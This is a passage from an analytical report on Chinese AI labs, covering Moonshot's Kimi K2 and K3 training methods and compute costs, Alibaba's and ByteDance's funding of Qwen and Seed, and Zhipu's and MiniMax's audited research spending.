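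Muon had a drawback, however. To score how relevant an earlier token is, the model multiplies that token's key by a similar list of numbers for the current token, called the query. With Muon, some of these scores grew out of control. In a test model with 53 billion parameters they soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to jumps in the training error and sometimes ruins the run. Moonshot's engineers added a correction and named the combination MuonClip. In simplified form, it works like this:

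1. After each training step, the software finds the highest score that each attention head produced.
2. If the score is above 100, the software divides 100 by it.
3. It multiplies the head's query parameters and key parameters by the square root of the result.

If the highest score was 400, the software would multiply both sets of parameters by √(100/400) = 0.5. The same text would then produce a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100. The software doesn't change heads with normal scores.

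During K2's training, the scores quickly rose to the limit of 100, then settled on their own after about 30% of the run. The training error never jumped, whereas DeepSeek later had repeated trouble training V4. Stability matters a lot to a lab with few chips because a failed run can waste weeks of computing.

#### Rewritten text and more experts

Moonshot also tried to get more out of scarce high-quality text. Training repeatedly on the same passage has diminishing returns, so Moonshot used a language model to rewrite passages in different styles and software to check that the meaning had survived. In a test on an early version of K2, the model answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly after one pass through ten rewritten versions of the text, compared with 23.8% after ten passes through the original. For K2 itself, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

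Moonshot also saved compute by using more experts. It trained small models that each used eight experts per token, drawn from pools of different sizes. To reach the same error, a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with 384, and a model with 256 needed 1.15 times as much. V3 has 256 experts and K2 has 384, so if the result holds at full size, K2 needed perhaps 13% less compute than it would have with V3's number of experts.

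The engineers also halved the number of attention heads, from V3's 128 to 64. In their tests, doubling the heads reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but increased the computation needed to run the model on long texts by 83%.

### What changed in K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights later that month. It launched an updated version, K3.1 Pro, in October and released the weights in November. Moonshot acknowledges in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that the difference is noticeable in use. In Moonshot's own results, K3 scores higher than both on some tests, such as searching the web for hard-to-find facts, but well below Fable 5 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions (43.5% against 53.3%, without tools).

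Outside testing also placed K3, the work of a start-up with rented chips, close to the best public models. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical commentary, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 points on its overall index. Fable 5 had 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol had 58.9, and the next-best open-weight model had 51.1.

K3 is much larger than K2, as well as different in design.

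| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Active share | 5.5% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Experts the router picks | 8 of 256 | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Main training per trillion tokens (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

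#### A memory that doesn't grow

Latent attention compresses what the chip stores for each earlier token, but the store still grows with the length of the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced a method that avoids this growth, called Kimi Delta Attention. Each head has a table S of 128 by 128 numbers, which stays the same size however long the text becomes. For every token, the model calculates a key k, a value v and a query q, each a list of 128 numbers, and then goes through four steps:

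1. It fades the table, multiplying each of the 128 rows by its own factor between 0 and 1. The factors depend on the current token, so some rows can lose their contents within a few tokens while others keep them for the whole document.
2. It looks up the value that the table currently holds under the key k.
3. It corrects the table by adding β × k × (v − the value it found), where β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.
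4. It looks up the query q, and the result is the head's output.

Written as formulas, with D for the fading factors, steps 2 and 3 are:

old value = kᵀ(DS)

new S = DS + β k (v − old value)

Keys have length 1, so if β is also 1, looking up k immediately afterwards gives the old value plus (v − old value), which is v. Simpler versions of this idea skip the correction and keep adding new entries, so a lookup returns a mix of the values stored under similar keys.

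The work per token is the same at the tenth token as at the millionth. But recall is imperfect, because a table of this size can keep at most 128 keys fully separate. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem on a very small model with a fixed memory. The model failed to retrieve an exact item 99.4% of the time, and adding a single layer of full attention eliminated the failures. The comparison is not quite fair, since the added layer also brings more memory. K3 likewise combines the two, using the new method in 69 of its 93 layers and the latent form of full attention in the other 24.

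*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates how much memory this saves. The 24 full-attention layers together store 27,648 bytes per token, and the other 69 layers need a fixed 0.23 gigabytes in total. A million-token text therefore uses about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 if all 93 layers used latent attention. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3's arrangement uses more memory.

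SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains why the saving is somewhat smaller in practice. Providers like to keep the processed form of a conversation so they don't have to reprocess it with every new message. The table changes with each token, so the software has to save copies of it along the way. One widely used program saves a copy every 32,000 tokens. For a million tokens, the copies take up about 7 gigabytes, which reduces the saving from almost fourfold to about threefold. DeepSeek's saving with V4 was larger, at tenfold.

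The method matters most for running the model on long texts. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, it let the experimental Kimi Linear model generate text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. It also helps with reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the model spends much of its time generating text. Moonshot could run such experiments with texts of up to a million tokens on a few hundred chips.

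#### Choosing between earlier layers

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on:

total after layer n = total before layer n + output of layer n

All outputs count equally. The total tends to grow as it goes through the model, so by the last of K3's 93 layers, something that an early layer worked out makes up only a small part of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced this sum with a weighted average. Each layer learns which earlier outputs are useful to it and gives them more weight:

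weight of output i = exp(w · bᵢ) / sum of exp(w · bⱼ) over all the earlier outputs

Here bᵢ is an earlier output and w is a list of numbers that the layer learns in training. The weights add up to one, so the total no longer grows with depth. K3 groups its layers into blocks of up to 12 and applies the weights to the blocks, because letting every layer draw on every earlier one would require sending a lot of data between chips.

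Moonshot's researchers tested the method on a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The method improved the model's results on every task they tried. According to SemiAnalysis, it yields 1.25 times as much progress from the same compute and adds about 4% more work when the model is spread over many chips. This is the clearest saving in training compute among K3's new components.

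#### Keeping 896 experts busy

For each token, K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts, a slightly smaller share than K2's 8 of 384. The extra saving is probably small, because Moonshot's tests for K2 had already shown diminishing returns, with a gain of only 1.15 times from enlarging the pool of experts by half. Although K3 picks a smaller share of its experts, it uses more than three times as many parameters on each token as K2 did, and a larger share of its total.

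The harder problem was running so many experts without wasting the chips' time. K3 compresses each token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, which halves the traffic. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka points out that another open-weight model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, uses essentially the same design. He describes K3 as a scaled-up Kimi Linear with this compression as the one new component.

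Moonshot also improved on DeepSeek's method of dividing work among experts, which changes each expert's bonus by a fixed amount. With almost 900 experts, a small change corrects an imbalance too slowly and a large one overshoots. Moonshot's software instead uses the latest scores to calculate the bonus each expert needs to get its fair share. If some experts are still overloaded, it temporarily copies them to other chips so that every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens.

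Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on the chips. If so, the model partly replaced engineers who are scarce and expensive everywhere.

### What the 2.5-fold gain measures

Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, meaning that K3's methods need about 40% of the training compute that K2's need to reach the same error on text held back from training. Moonshot measured this by fitting a curve of error against training compute for each model's methods.

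The figure covers K3's design, data and training methods together, so it doesn't show what each contributed. If the 1.25-fold gain from Attention Residuals carried over to K3 and the gains multiply, everything else contributed a factor of two. Better data could account for much of that. This matters because rivals can copy a published design but cannot easily copy a data set.

The gain of 2.5 also counts arithmetic operations, not money. A very sparse model can need fewer operations and still leave chips idle while they wait for data, which is why Moonshot put so much work into balancing the load. The figure also covers only how well the model predicts text. For the later stages, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to match them. During training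 and testing, it created 51 million isolated virtual computers for the models to work in. The figure leaves out both the resources used in these later stages and whatever they added to K3's abilities.

Moonshot made the measurement itself, and it is hard for outsiders to check because nobody else has the training data for K2 and K3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), another model, uses Kimi Delta Attention in 36 of its 48 layers and also uses Attention Residuals. This is indirect evidence that the design works, since its developers probably would not have adopted methods that failed for them, but it doesn't show how large the gain in K3 was.

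Even if the 2.5-fold figure is right, it isn't exceptional. K3 came out a year after K2, and estimates of the yearly gain for the whole field are larger, at 3.5 times from Whitfill and colleagues and 4 times from Amodei. These measures differ, and later-stage training may have added a good deal to Moonshot's gain. But it would be hard to argue from the 2.5-fold figure that scarcity made Moonshot improve its methods faster than its richer rivals.

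### Twenty thousand chips from Alibaba

Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the deal was for H200s, the most powerful chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Alibaba denied providing H200s but did not deny the deal, and it declined to say which chips it had supplied. The chips' location is also unclear. They provide a large part of Moonshot's computing, but not all of it. A White House official has accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and of distilling an Anthropic model.

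The size of the cluster allows a rough illustration of the cost. Suppose that Moonshot used all 20,000 chips for 90 days and paid $2 per chip-hour, the price that DeepSeek assumed for V3:

20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $86 million

That is about 15 times V3's $5.6 million. Both the 90 days and the price are assumptions, and 90 days looks long for the final run alone. If the chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, they could have trained K3 on 85 trillion tokens in that time, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4. Moonshot more likely needed the cluster for less time, or used part of the time for experiments and reinforcement learning.

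Renting the cluster for a whole year at the same price would cost about $350 million, which few start-ups could pay without investors. But that is about a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Moonshot therefore got near the frontier with money that was abundant by the standards of most industries, though not by those of American AI labs.

Moonshot also avoided the cost of buying the chips. Alibaba, one of its largest investors, expects the companies it backs to use its cloud, so some of the money it invests may come back as rent. If Alibaba owns the chips, it probably paid for them largely from its e-commerce and cloud earnings. In that case, Moonshot's investors had to cover only the rent, while a profitable company took on the larger and longer commitment. A fall in AI valuations could still have left Moonshot unable to pay the rent, but Alibaba could then have used the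 chips for its own models. Some people at Alibaba were reportedly disappointed that K3 had beaten those models with similar resources.

Even with this cluster and its other chips, Moonshot did not have enough compute after K3 launched. Within hours, the model topped WebDev Arena, where people compare models' web programming without knowing which model is which. Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions because of the shortage, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

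K3's size made the shortage worse. Excluding attention, it needs about three times as much compute per token as K2. At four bits per parameter, its weights take about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 closely connected chips. Chips serving customers can't be used to train the next model.

Moonshot was turning away people who wanted to pay that month, so demand did not limit it. It is harder to say whether money or chips did. A richer company might have reserved more capacity before the launch, if anyone in China had enough chips to rent out.

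### How much of K3 was efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by how efficiently a lab uses it. If Moonshot's measurement is right, efficiency contributed a factor of 2.5. The contribution from extra hardware depends on the number of training tokens. K3 has 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2, so its main training would have taken 3.2 times as much compute with the same 15.5 trillion tokens. That is probably the minimum, since it would be odd for Moonshot to have trained a much larger model on less text. With 33 trillion tokens, as for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the factor would be 6.8.

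Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit between them. In the first case, efficiency's share is

log 2.5 / (log 2.5 + log 3.2) ≈ 44%

The table gives the same calculation for the other cases. The days and costs assume V3's speed per chip and $2 per chip-hour.

| If K3's main training used | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of K2 | Days on 20,000 chips | Cost | Share due to efficiency |
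|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion tokens, like K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 | 16 | $16 million | 44% |
| 33 trillion tokens, like V4 Pro | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6.8 | 35 | $33 million | 32% |
| The whole cluster for 90 days | 5.3 × 10^25 | 18 | 90 | $86 million | 24% |

More hardware therefore accounts for more than half of the base model's improvement, and perhaps as much as three quarters. The estimate excludes the later stages of training, where Moonshot surely used far more compute than it did for K2 but may also have found better methods.

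Better methods alone would not have kept Moonshot near the frontier. If effective compute at the frontier grows about 17-fold a year, as the 2025 growth rates imply, a 2.5-fold gain from better methods is worth about four months of progress. Using only as much compute as it had for K2, Moonshot would have fallen about eight months further behind over the year. With the extra compute used to train on 33 trillion tokens, its effective compute would also have grown 17-fold, just enough to keep it from falling further behind.

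## Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance: labs paid for from company profits

Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their AI labs mainly with money from their other businesses. Most of Alibaba's profit comes from online shopping. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, still gets most of its revenue from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Both companies face the same export controls as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so their record indicates what Chinese labs can do with plenty of money but few chips.

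### What the two companies spend

In February 2025 Alibaba announced it would invest more than 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. In November 2025 its finance chief said the company had spent about 120 billion yuan on this in the previous four quarters. It then spent almost as much in the two quarters from April to September 2026. In the second of those quarters its capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan, 60% more than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Higher prices for chip components account for part of the increase, so Alibaba's computing capacity probably grew more slowly than its spending.

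ByteDance is private, and its figures come from press reports based on unnamed sources. Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that by May 2026 it had raised its capital spending budget for the year by at least 25%. 丁 (2026) reported in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* that by September it was discussing spending up to $70 billion that year, more than double the 2025 total, and possibly $100 billion in 2027.

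The American averages below come from two totals for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites an estimate of at least $350 billion for 2025, and 丁 gives $725 billion for 2026.

| Capital spending (US$ billion) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 17 (October 2024 to September 2025) | 17.5 (April to September only) |
| ByteDance | under 35 | up to 70, under discussion |
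| Average of the four American companies | at least 88 | about 181 |

At its 2026 rate, Alibaba spends about a fifth as much as the average American giant. ByteDance would spend well over a third as much if it used the full $70 billion. Still, Alibaba's $17 billion for 2025 is about what OpenAI spent on compute that year, although much of Alibaba's capacity serves cloud customers.

Alibaba does not publish the Qwen lab's budget. It reports the lab together with the Qwen chatbot and an office product, in a division that had 7.8 billion yuan of revenue from April to September 2026 and lost 24.4 billion. The division therefore cost about 32 billion yuan ($4.8 billion) in those six months, some of which was spent on answering chatbot users. Alibaba could easily afford this, since its e-commerce profit from April to June was nearly three times the division's loss in the same quarter (Alibaba,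 2026).

### How profits differ from speculative capital

If an AI start-up fails, its investors may lose everything they put in, whereas Alibaba's shareholders would bear the loss from a failed bet on AI but still own a profitable shopping business. The bigger difference is that a start-up that loses money has to ask investors for more every year or so, and they can stop its spending by refusing. Alibaba's managers can keep paying for a lab with money the shopping business has already earned.

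They have done so while the company's finances worsened sharply. Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus what it invests, went from an inflow of 73.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2025 to an outflow of 46.6 billion the following year, partly because of a price war in food delivery. In the next quarter alone the outflow was 44.7 billion, and net profit fell 75% from a year earlier. A start-up with such figures would need new investors quickly, but Alibaba still had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments, enough to cover outflows at that rate for about ten quarters, ignoring its debts. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, though he also expects the heaviest investment to come before then.

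Managers can also change their priorities. Between July and September 2025, Alibaba spent 35 billion yuan on the food-delivery price war, more than its entire capital spending for the quarter. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) describes how AI had become the priority a year later. Since Alibaba moved so much money towards AI within a year, it could also move that money elsewhere.

Profit-funded labs are exposed to ordinary recessions. If consumers cut back, they would spend less on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. There was some sign of this between April and June 2026, when Alibaba's revenue from merchants' advertising and commissions fell 7%. Alibaba says this revenue would have grown 1% without a change in how it accounts for incentives to merchants, but it also reported weaker trade. A fall in AI valuations would not directly reduce spending on Taobao, but a large enough crash in AI shares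 might help cause a recession.

The two companies also no longer rely only on profits. In August 2026 Alibaba raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) for AI by selling new shares. The buyers presumably hoped the shares would rise, which makes this money closer to speculative capital. But it came too late to pay for training Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba launched on 2 August.

ByteDance borrowed instead. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* puts its net profit in the first half of 2026 at $20 billion. At that rate, a year's profits would not cover $70 billion of capital spending. In September banks agreed to lend it $29.6 billion, more than the $20 billion it had asked for, at an interest rate only 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark. The loan is for general purposes, but it makes higher AI spending easier. It is not speculative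 capital, because the banks get no share of the gains if AI succeeds. They lend at such a low rate because TikTok and Douyin make money. Those terms could change, since ByteDance's net margin fell from 26% in 2023 to 16.7% in the first half of 2026, as 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reports.

Some of Alibaba's revenue also depends on speculative investors, because its cloud customers include AI start-ups. Moonshot's rent for 20,000 chips, estimated earlier at $350 million a year, would be about 3% of Alibaba's revenue from AI-related cloud products. Losing Moonshot in a crash would therefore hardly matter to Alibaba, but losing many start-ups at once might.

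### From Qwen3 to Qwen4-Max

Alibaba releases the weights of most Qwen models but has usually kept the largest ones, called Max, closed.

| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2025 | September 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Total parameters | 235 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion for lookups |
| Active parameters | 22 billion | about 69 billion (implied) | 95 billion | 71 billion |
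| Main training per trillion tokens (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| Weights | open | closed | open | closed |

Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3-Max under the title "Just Scale it". The model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Luong gives its training compute as 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies the 69 billion active parameters in the table. That is five times the compute of the main training of Moonshot's K2, released two months earlier, and about one and a half times what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro the following spring. The Qwen team had a lot of compute by Chinese standards but not by American ones. Luong puts Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the gap in useful compute was likely smaller.

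Qwen3.7-Max, also closed, ranked first among Chinese models when it came out in 2026, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Moonshot's K3 followed in July. Within weeks Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and released its weights, a first for a Max model, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the downloadable version handles only text. Alibaba went back to closed weights with Qwen4-Max and promised open versions of smaller models.

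#### What changed in Qwen4-Max

Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of an older design, whereas the team rebuilt much of Qwen4-Max. A detailed account by 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, describes three main changes:

- **Attention.** Out of every four layers, three use a memory of fixed size, much as in Kimi K3. The fourth picks out relevant blocks of text with an indexer, much as in DeepSeek's recent models.
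- **Connections between layers.** Instead of one running total, Qwen4-Max has four parallel ones, and each layer learns how much to read from them and write to them.
- **Lookups.** In the second layer, the model looks up stored numbers for short sequences of tokens. This is where the extra 328 billion parameters are. Looking something up takes almost no arithmetic, so the model can store more without needing much more compute.

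박 points out that the second change resembles published work on "hyper-connections" and the third resembles a DeepSeek method called Engram. The Qwen team cited neither and did not publish its formulas, so outsiders can't tell how close the methods are. Still, Alibaba is clearly working on the same ways of saving compute as DeepSeek and Moonshot, even though it has far more money.

After the main stage of training, the team measured how well Qwen4-Max predicts text, using the average number of bits needed to encode each byte. It needed 5% to 13% fewer bits than Qwen3.8-Max in all four fields tested, with a quarter fewer active parameters. Its training error never jumped. The average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67, partly because the model used fewer tokens.

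The finished Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led each of the others. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, against 74.2 for Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

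### A chip shortage that money has not solved

In November 2026 Wu lowered his forecast for Alibaba's cloud revenue growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. He said new export controls would affect Alibaba's products and had made its supply uncertain. He also said Alibaba might cut its total investment plan and its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Executives have reasons to blame regulation for a lower forecast, but weak demand is an unlikely explanation because cloud revenue from outside customers had just grown 64% in a year.

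Alibaba's profits have at least let it spend several years developing an alternative to foreign chips. Few start-ups could pay for both a frontier lab and a chip company. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, plans to start mass production in early 2027 of the Zhenwu V900, an AI chip with three times the computing performance of its current one. Wu said Qwen was already training its next model on T-Head's chips. This would be a notable step if the model turns out well, because Chinese developers have usually trained on foreign chips and used domestic ones only to run finished models.

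### ByteDance's Seed and Doubao

ByteDance's research team, Seed, develops the company's language and video models. ByteDance offers them to consumers in Doubao, one of the most widely used AI apps in China, and sells access to businesses through its cloud service, Volcano Engine. Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, it mostly keeps its models closed. It released Seed 2.1 in June 2026. Its Seedance is one of the world's leading video models.

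ByteDance ought to be the best test of what a Chinese lab can do with plenty of money, but the evidence is thin, partly because outsiders can't examine its models' weights. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance used compute inefficiently on an earlier model, Doubao Pro. If so, ByteDance had enough compute to make a stronger model. Its total spending is also a poor guide to what Seed gets, because Doubao's many users need computing too. ByteDance is spending a growing share of its budget on Chinese chips, partly to reduce its political risk. These are generally less capable than Nvidia's best, so ByteDance probably gets less computing for $70 billion than Microsoft would.

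### A rich parent and a better model

Qwen is evidence against the entry claim. Alibaba paid for Qwen3.8-Max and its predecessors without raising money from investors for the purpose, and its own results, though mixed, show that Qwen is competitive with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its models, so Qwen, like DeepSeek, may owe some of its strength to work that American investors paid for. But Alibaba is less of a special case than DeepSeek, which depended on one hedge fund and its founder. Tencent, another profitable Chinese company, spent 65.1 billion yuan on capital investment between July and September 2026, more than Alibaba did.

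Company profits protect these labs from investors who want to leave, but it is less certain that the companies would keep racing after a crash. Wu justifies the spending by customer demand and says it should pay for itself within three years. If start-ups failed and other businesses lost interest in AI, his case would weaken even though Alibaba still had the money. Competition from OpenAI and Anthropic is presumably another motive, and that motive would weaken too if they could no longer fund larger models.

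Moonshot's success suggests that the best Chinese model need not come from the richest company. K3 beat Alibaba's models on key benchmarks after training on chips rented from Alibaba, and K3.1 still leads Qwen4-Max by almost 19 points on Terminal-Bench. Qwen probably did not fall behind in the main stage of training, because Qwen4-Max did better than K3.1 Pro in all four fields on Alibaba's tests of text prediction. Those tests may favour Qwen if the text resembles its training data, but if they are fair, Moonshot gained its advantage in the later stages.

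Moonshot and Qwen reportedly had similar resources, even though Qwen's parent, Alibaba, is very rich, so Moonshot's win over Qwen does not show that hardware hardly matters. Qwen has to compete for chips with Alibaba's customers, because Alibaba earns rent on the chips it lets to them and nothing immediate on those it gives to Qwen. Qwen also spreads its work over more fields, including images, video and music. Skill and focus can decide the ranking between labs with similar compute. The gap with the leading American labs is much larger, and Moonshot's win is no evidence that skill can close it.

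## Zhipu, MiniMax and the start-ups that stopped: what the accounts show

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish audited accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These accounts are the best public evidence of what a Chinese lab spends, because DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and Alibaba reports the Qwen lab together with other products.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. The company calls itself Z.ai abroad, and its registered name is Knowledge Atlas Technology. It makes the GLM series of language models, which it sells mostly to businesses and developers. MiniMax makes video and voice models as well as language models, and earns most of its revenue outside mainland China.

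### Research costs several times revenue

The table draws on the companies' listing documents and later results, including Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The figure for MiniMax's research spending in 2025 comes from Kosmo, a Malaysian newspaper, and the figure for Zhipu's compute comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Zhipu reports in yuan, which the table converts at 7.2 to the dollar up to 2025 and 6.72 for 2026.

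| US$ million | Revenue | Research and development | Of this, compute | Net loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2023 | 17 | 73 | – | 109 | 86 |
| Zhipu, 2024 | 43 | 305 | – | 411 | 342 |
| Zhipu, 2025 | 101 | 442 | 216 (year to June) | 655 | 442 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 142 | 317 | – | 308 | 292 |
| MiniMax, 2023 | 3 | 70 | 47 | 269 | 89 |
| MiniMax, 2024 | 31 | 189 | 141 | 465 | 244 |
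| MiniMax, 2025 | 79 | 253 | 142 (to September) | 512 (to September) | 186 (to September) |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | 117 | 297 | – | 358 | 293 |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), presumably using a different exchange rate.

The net losses make the companies look worse off than they were. Before the listings, investors held shares that they could make the company buy back in certain circumstances, so accountants treated the shares as debts. At MiniMax these debts grew with the company's valuation, and each increase counted as a loss although no money left the company. These increases made up $313 million of MiniMax's $512 million loss in the first nine months of 2025. The adjusted losses exclude such changes, share-based pay and listing costs.

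Even so, neither company could have paid for its research without investors. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers) would have covered 7% of its research spending. Zhipu's would have covered 12%, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

Zhipu had raised more than 8.36 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in eight rounds before it listed, less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in September 2025 alone. Not all of this was speculative capital. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan, and local governments usually want jobs and industry as well as a return. Zhipu used 327 million yuan a month in the first half of that year, and at that rate its cash in June would have lasted about eight months. Bank credit gave it more time,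 and by October its cash, short-term investments and agreed loans came to 8.9 billion yuan, enough for more than two years at the same rate.

The two companies therefore can't refute the entry claim, but their accounts give an idea of what entry costs. From 2022 to September 2025, MiniMax spent $334 million on research compute for all its language, video and voice models. That is less than the computing cost of a single frontier training run, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at $500 million.

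Lower pay for engineers explains little of the difference. In the first nine months of 2025, compute made up 79% of MiniMax's research spending and staff costs 16%, so doubling its researchers' pay would have raised research spending by about a sixth. MiniMax also had enough money to spend $85 million on promotion in 2024, equal to 60% of its spending on research compute, though it cut promotion spending the following year.

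Both companies rent most of their compute. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, a strategy the company calls "light-asset". Zhipu's capital spending fell by 84% in 2025, to 75 million yuan, because it switched from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service. Comparisons of capital spending therefore include almost none of what these labs spend on compute. Renting would let them cut costs quickly in a crash, but they would then have few chips to train on.

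### Experiments cost more than final runs

Denain and Wu used the accounts to estimate how much of each company's research compute went into final training runs. They compared a year of spending with the models that the company released over a year starting one quarter later, since a lab pays for most of a model's computing before it releases the model. They estimated the cost of each final run with this formula:

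cost = FLOP / (chip's maximum FLOP per second × share of maximum achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives the number of chip-hours. For most models they assumed H800 chips, which DeepSeek used for V3, running at roughly 15% to 35% of their maximum in the main stage of training and costing $1.50 to $3 an hour. For a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, these ranges give a cost of between $4 million and nearly $19 million.

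By the central estimates, final training runs accounted for 12.3% of research compute spending at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. The rest went on trial models, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

Denain and Wu say their MiniMax estimate covers October 2024 to September 2025, but the $141 million they give for research compute is the company's total for calendar 2024. MiniMax's accounts add up to $180 million for the period they say they used. If they divided by $141 million, the correct share for final runs would be about 18%. The Zhipu total may also be for a calendar year. Both shares are of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips often stand idle between experiments.

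None of this changes the conclusion that most of the money goes on experiments, which makes comparisons based on one run misleading. Denain and Wu estimate that for each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spends $10.40 on research compute and MiniMax spends $4.40. Two labs with equally expensive final runs could therefore have very different budgets. Comparing one lab's final run with another lab's whole budget, as people did with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, is worse because it can exaggerate the gap about tenfold. A lab also has to pay for experiments every month, whether or not it has a model to release, so being able to afford one final run isn't enough to keep it competing.

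The split also bears on how much these labs copied. A lab that could reuse its rivals' discoveries would need few experiments and could spend most of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's final-run share is higher than OpenAI's, which is consistent with copying. But it falls to 12.2% without the final runs of MiniMax's Hailuo video models. That figure is too low, because the total still includes video experiments. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

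The figures are evidence against the idea that Zhipu came near the frontier by skipping the research. But some of its experiments may have been part of copying rivals' methods, because a lab that knows a method works may still have to experiment to find out how.

### GLM-5.2: what Zhipu's budget bought

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. CAISI, a US government body, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about level overall with a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI has no obvious reason to favor a Chinese company, so its assessment is stronger evidence than Zhipu's own tests.

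GLM-5.2 is a successor to GLM-5, which came out in February 2026. By Zhipu's account, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its main training took 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's. At V3's training speed and assumed rental price, that would have cost about $11 million. Zhipu spent 40 times that amount on research in 2025.

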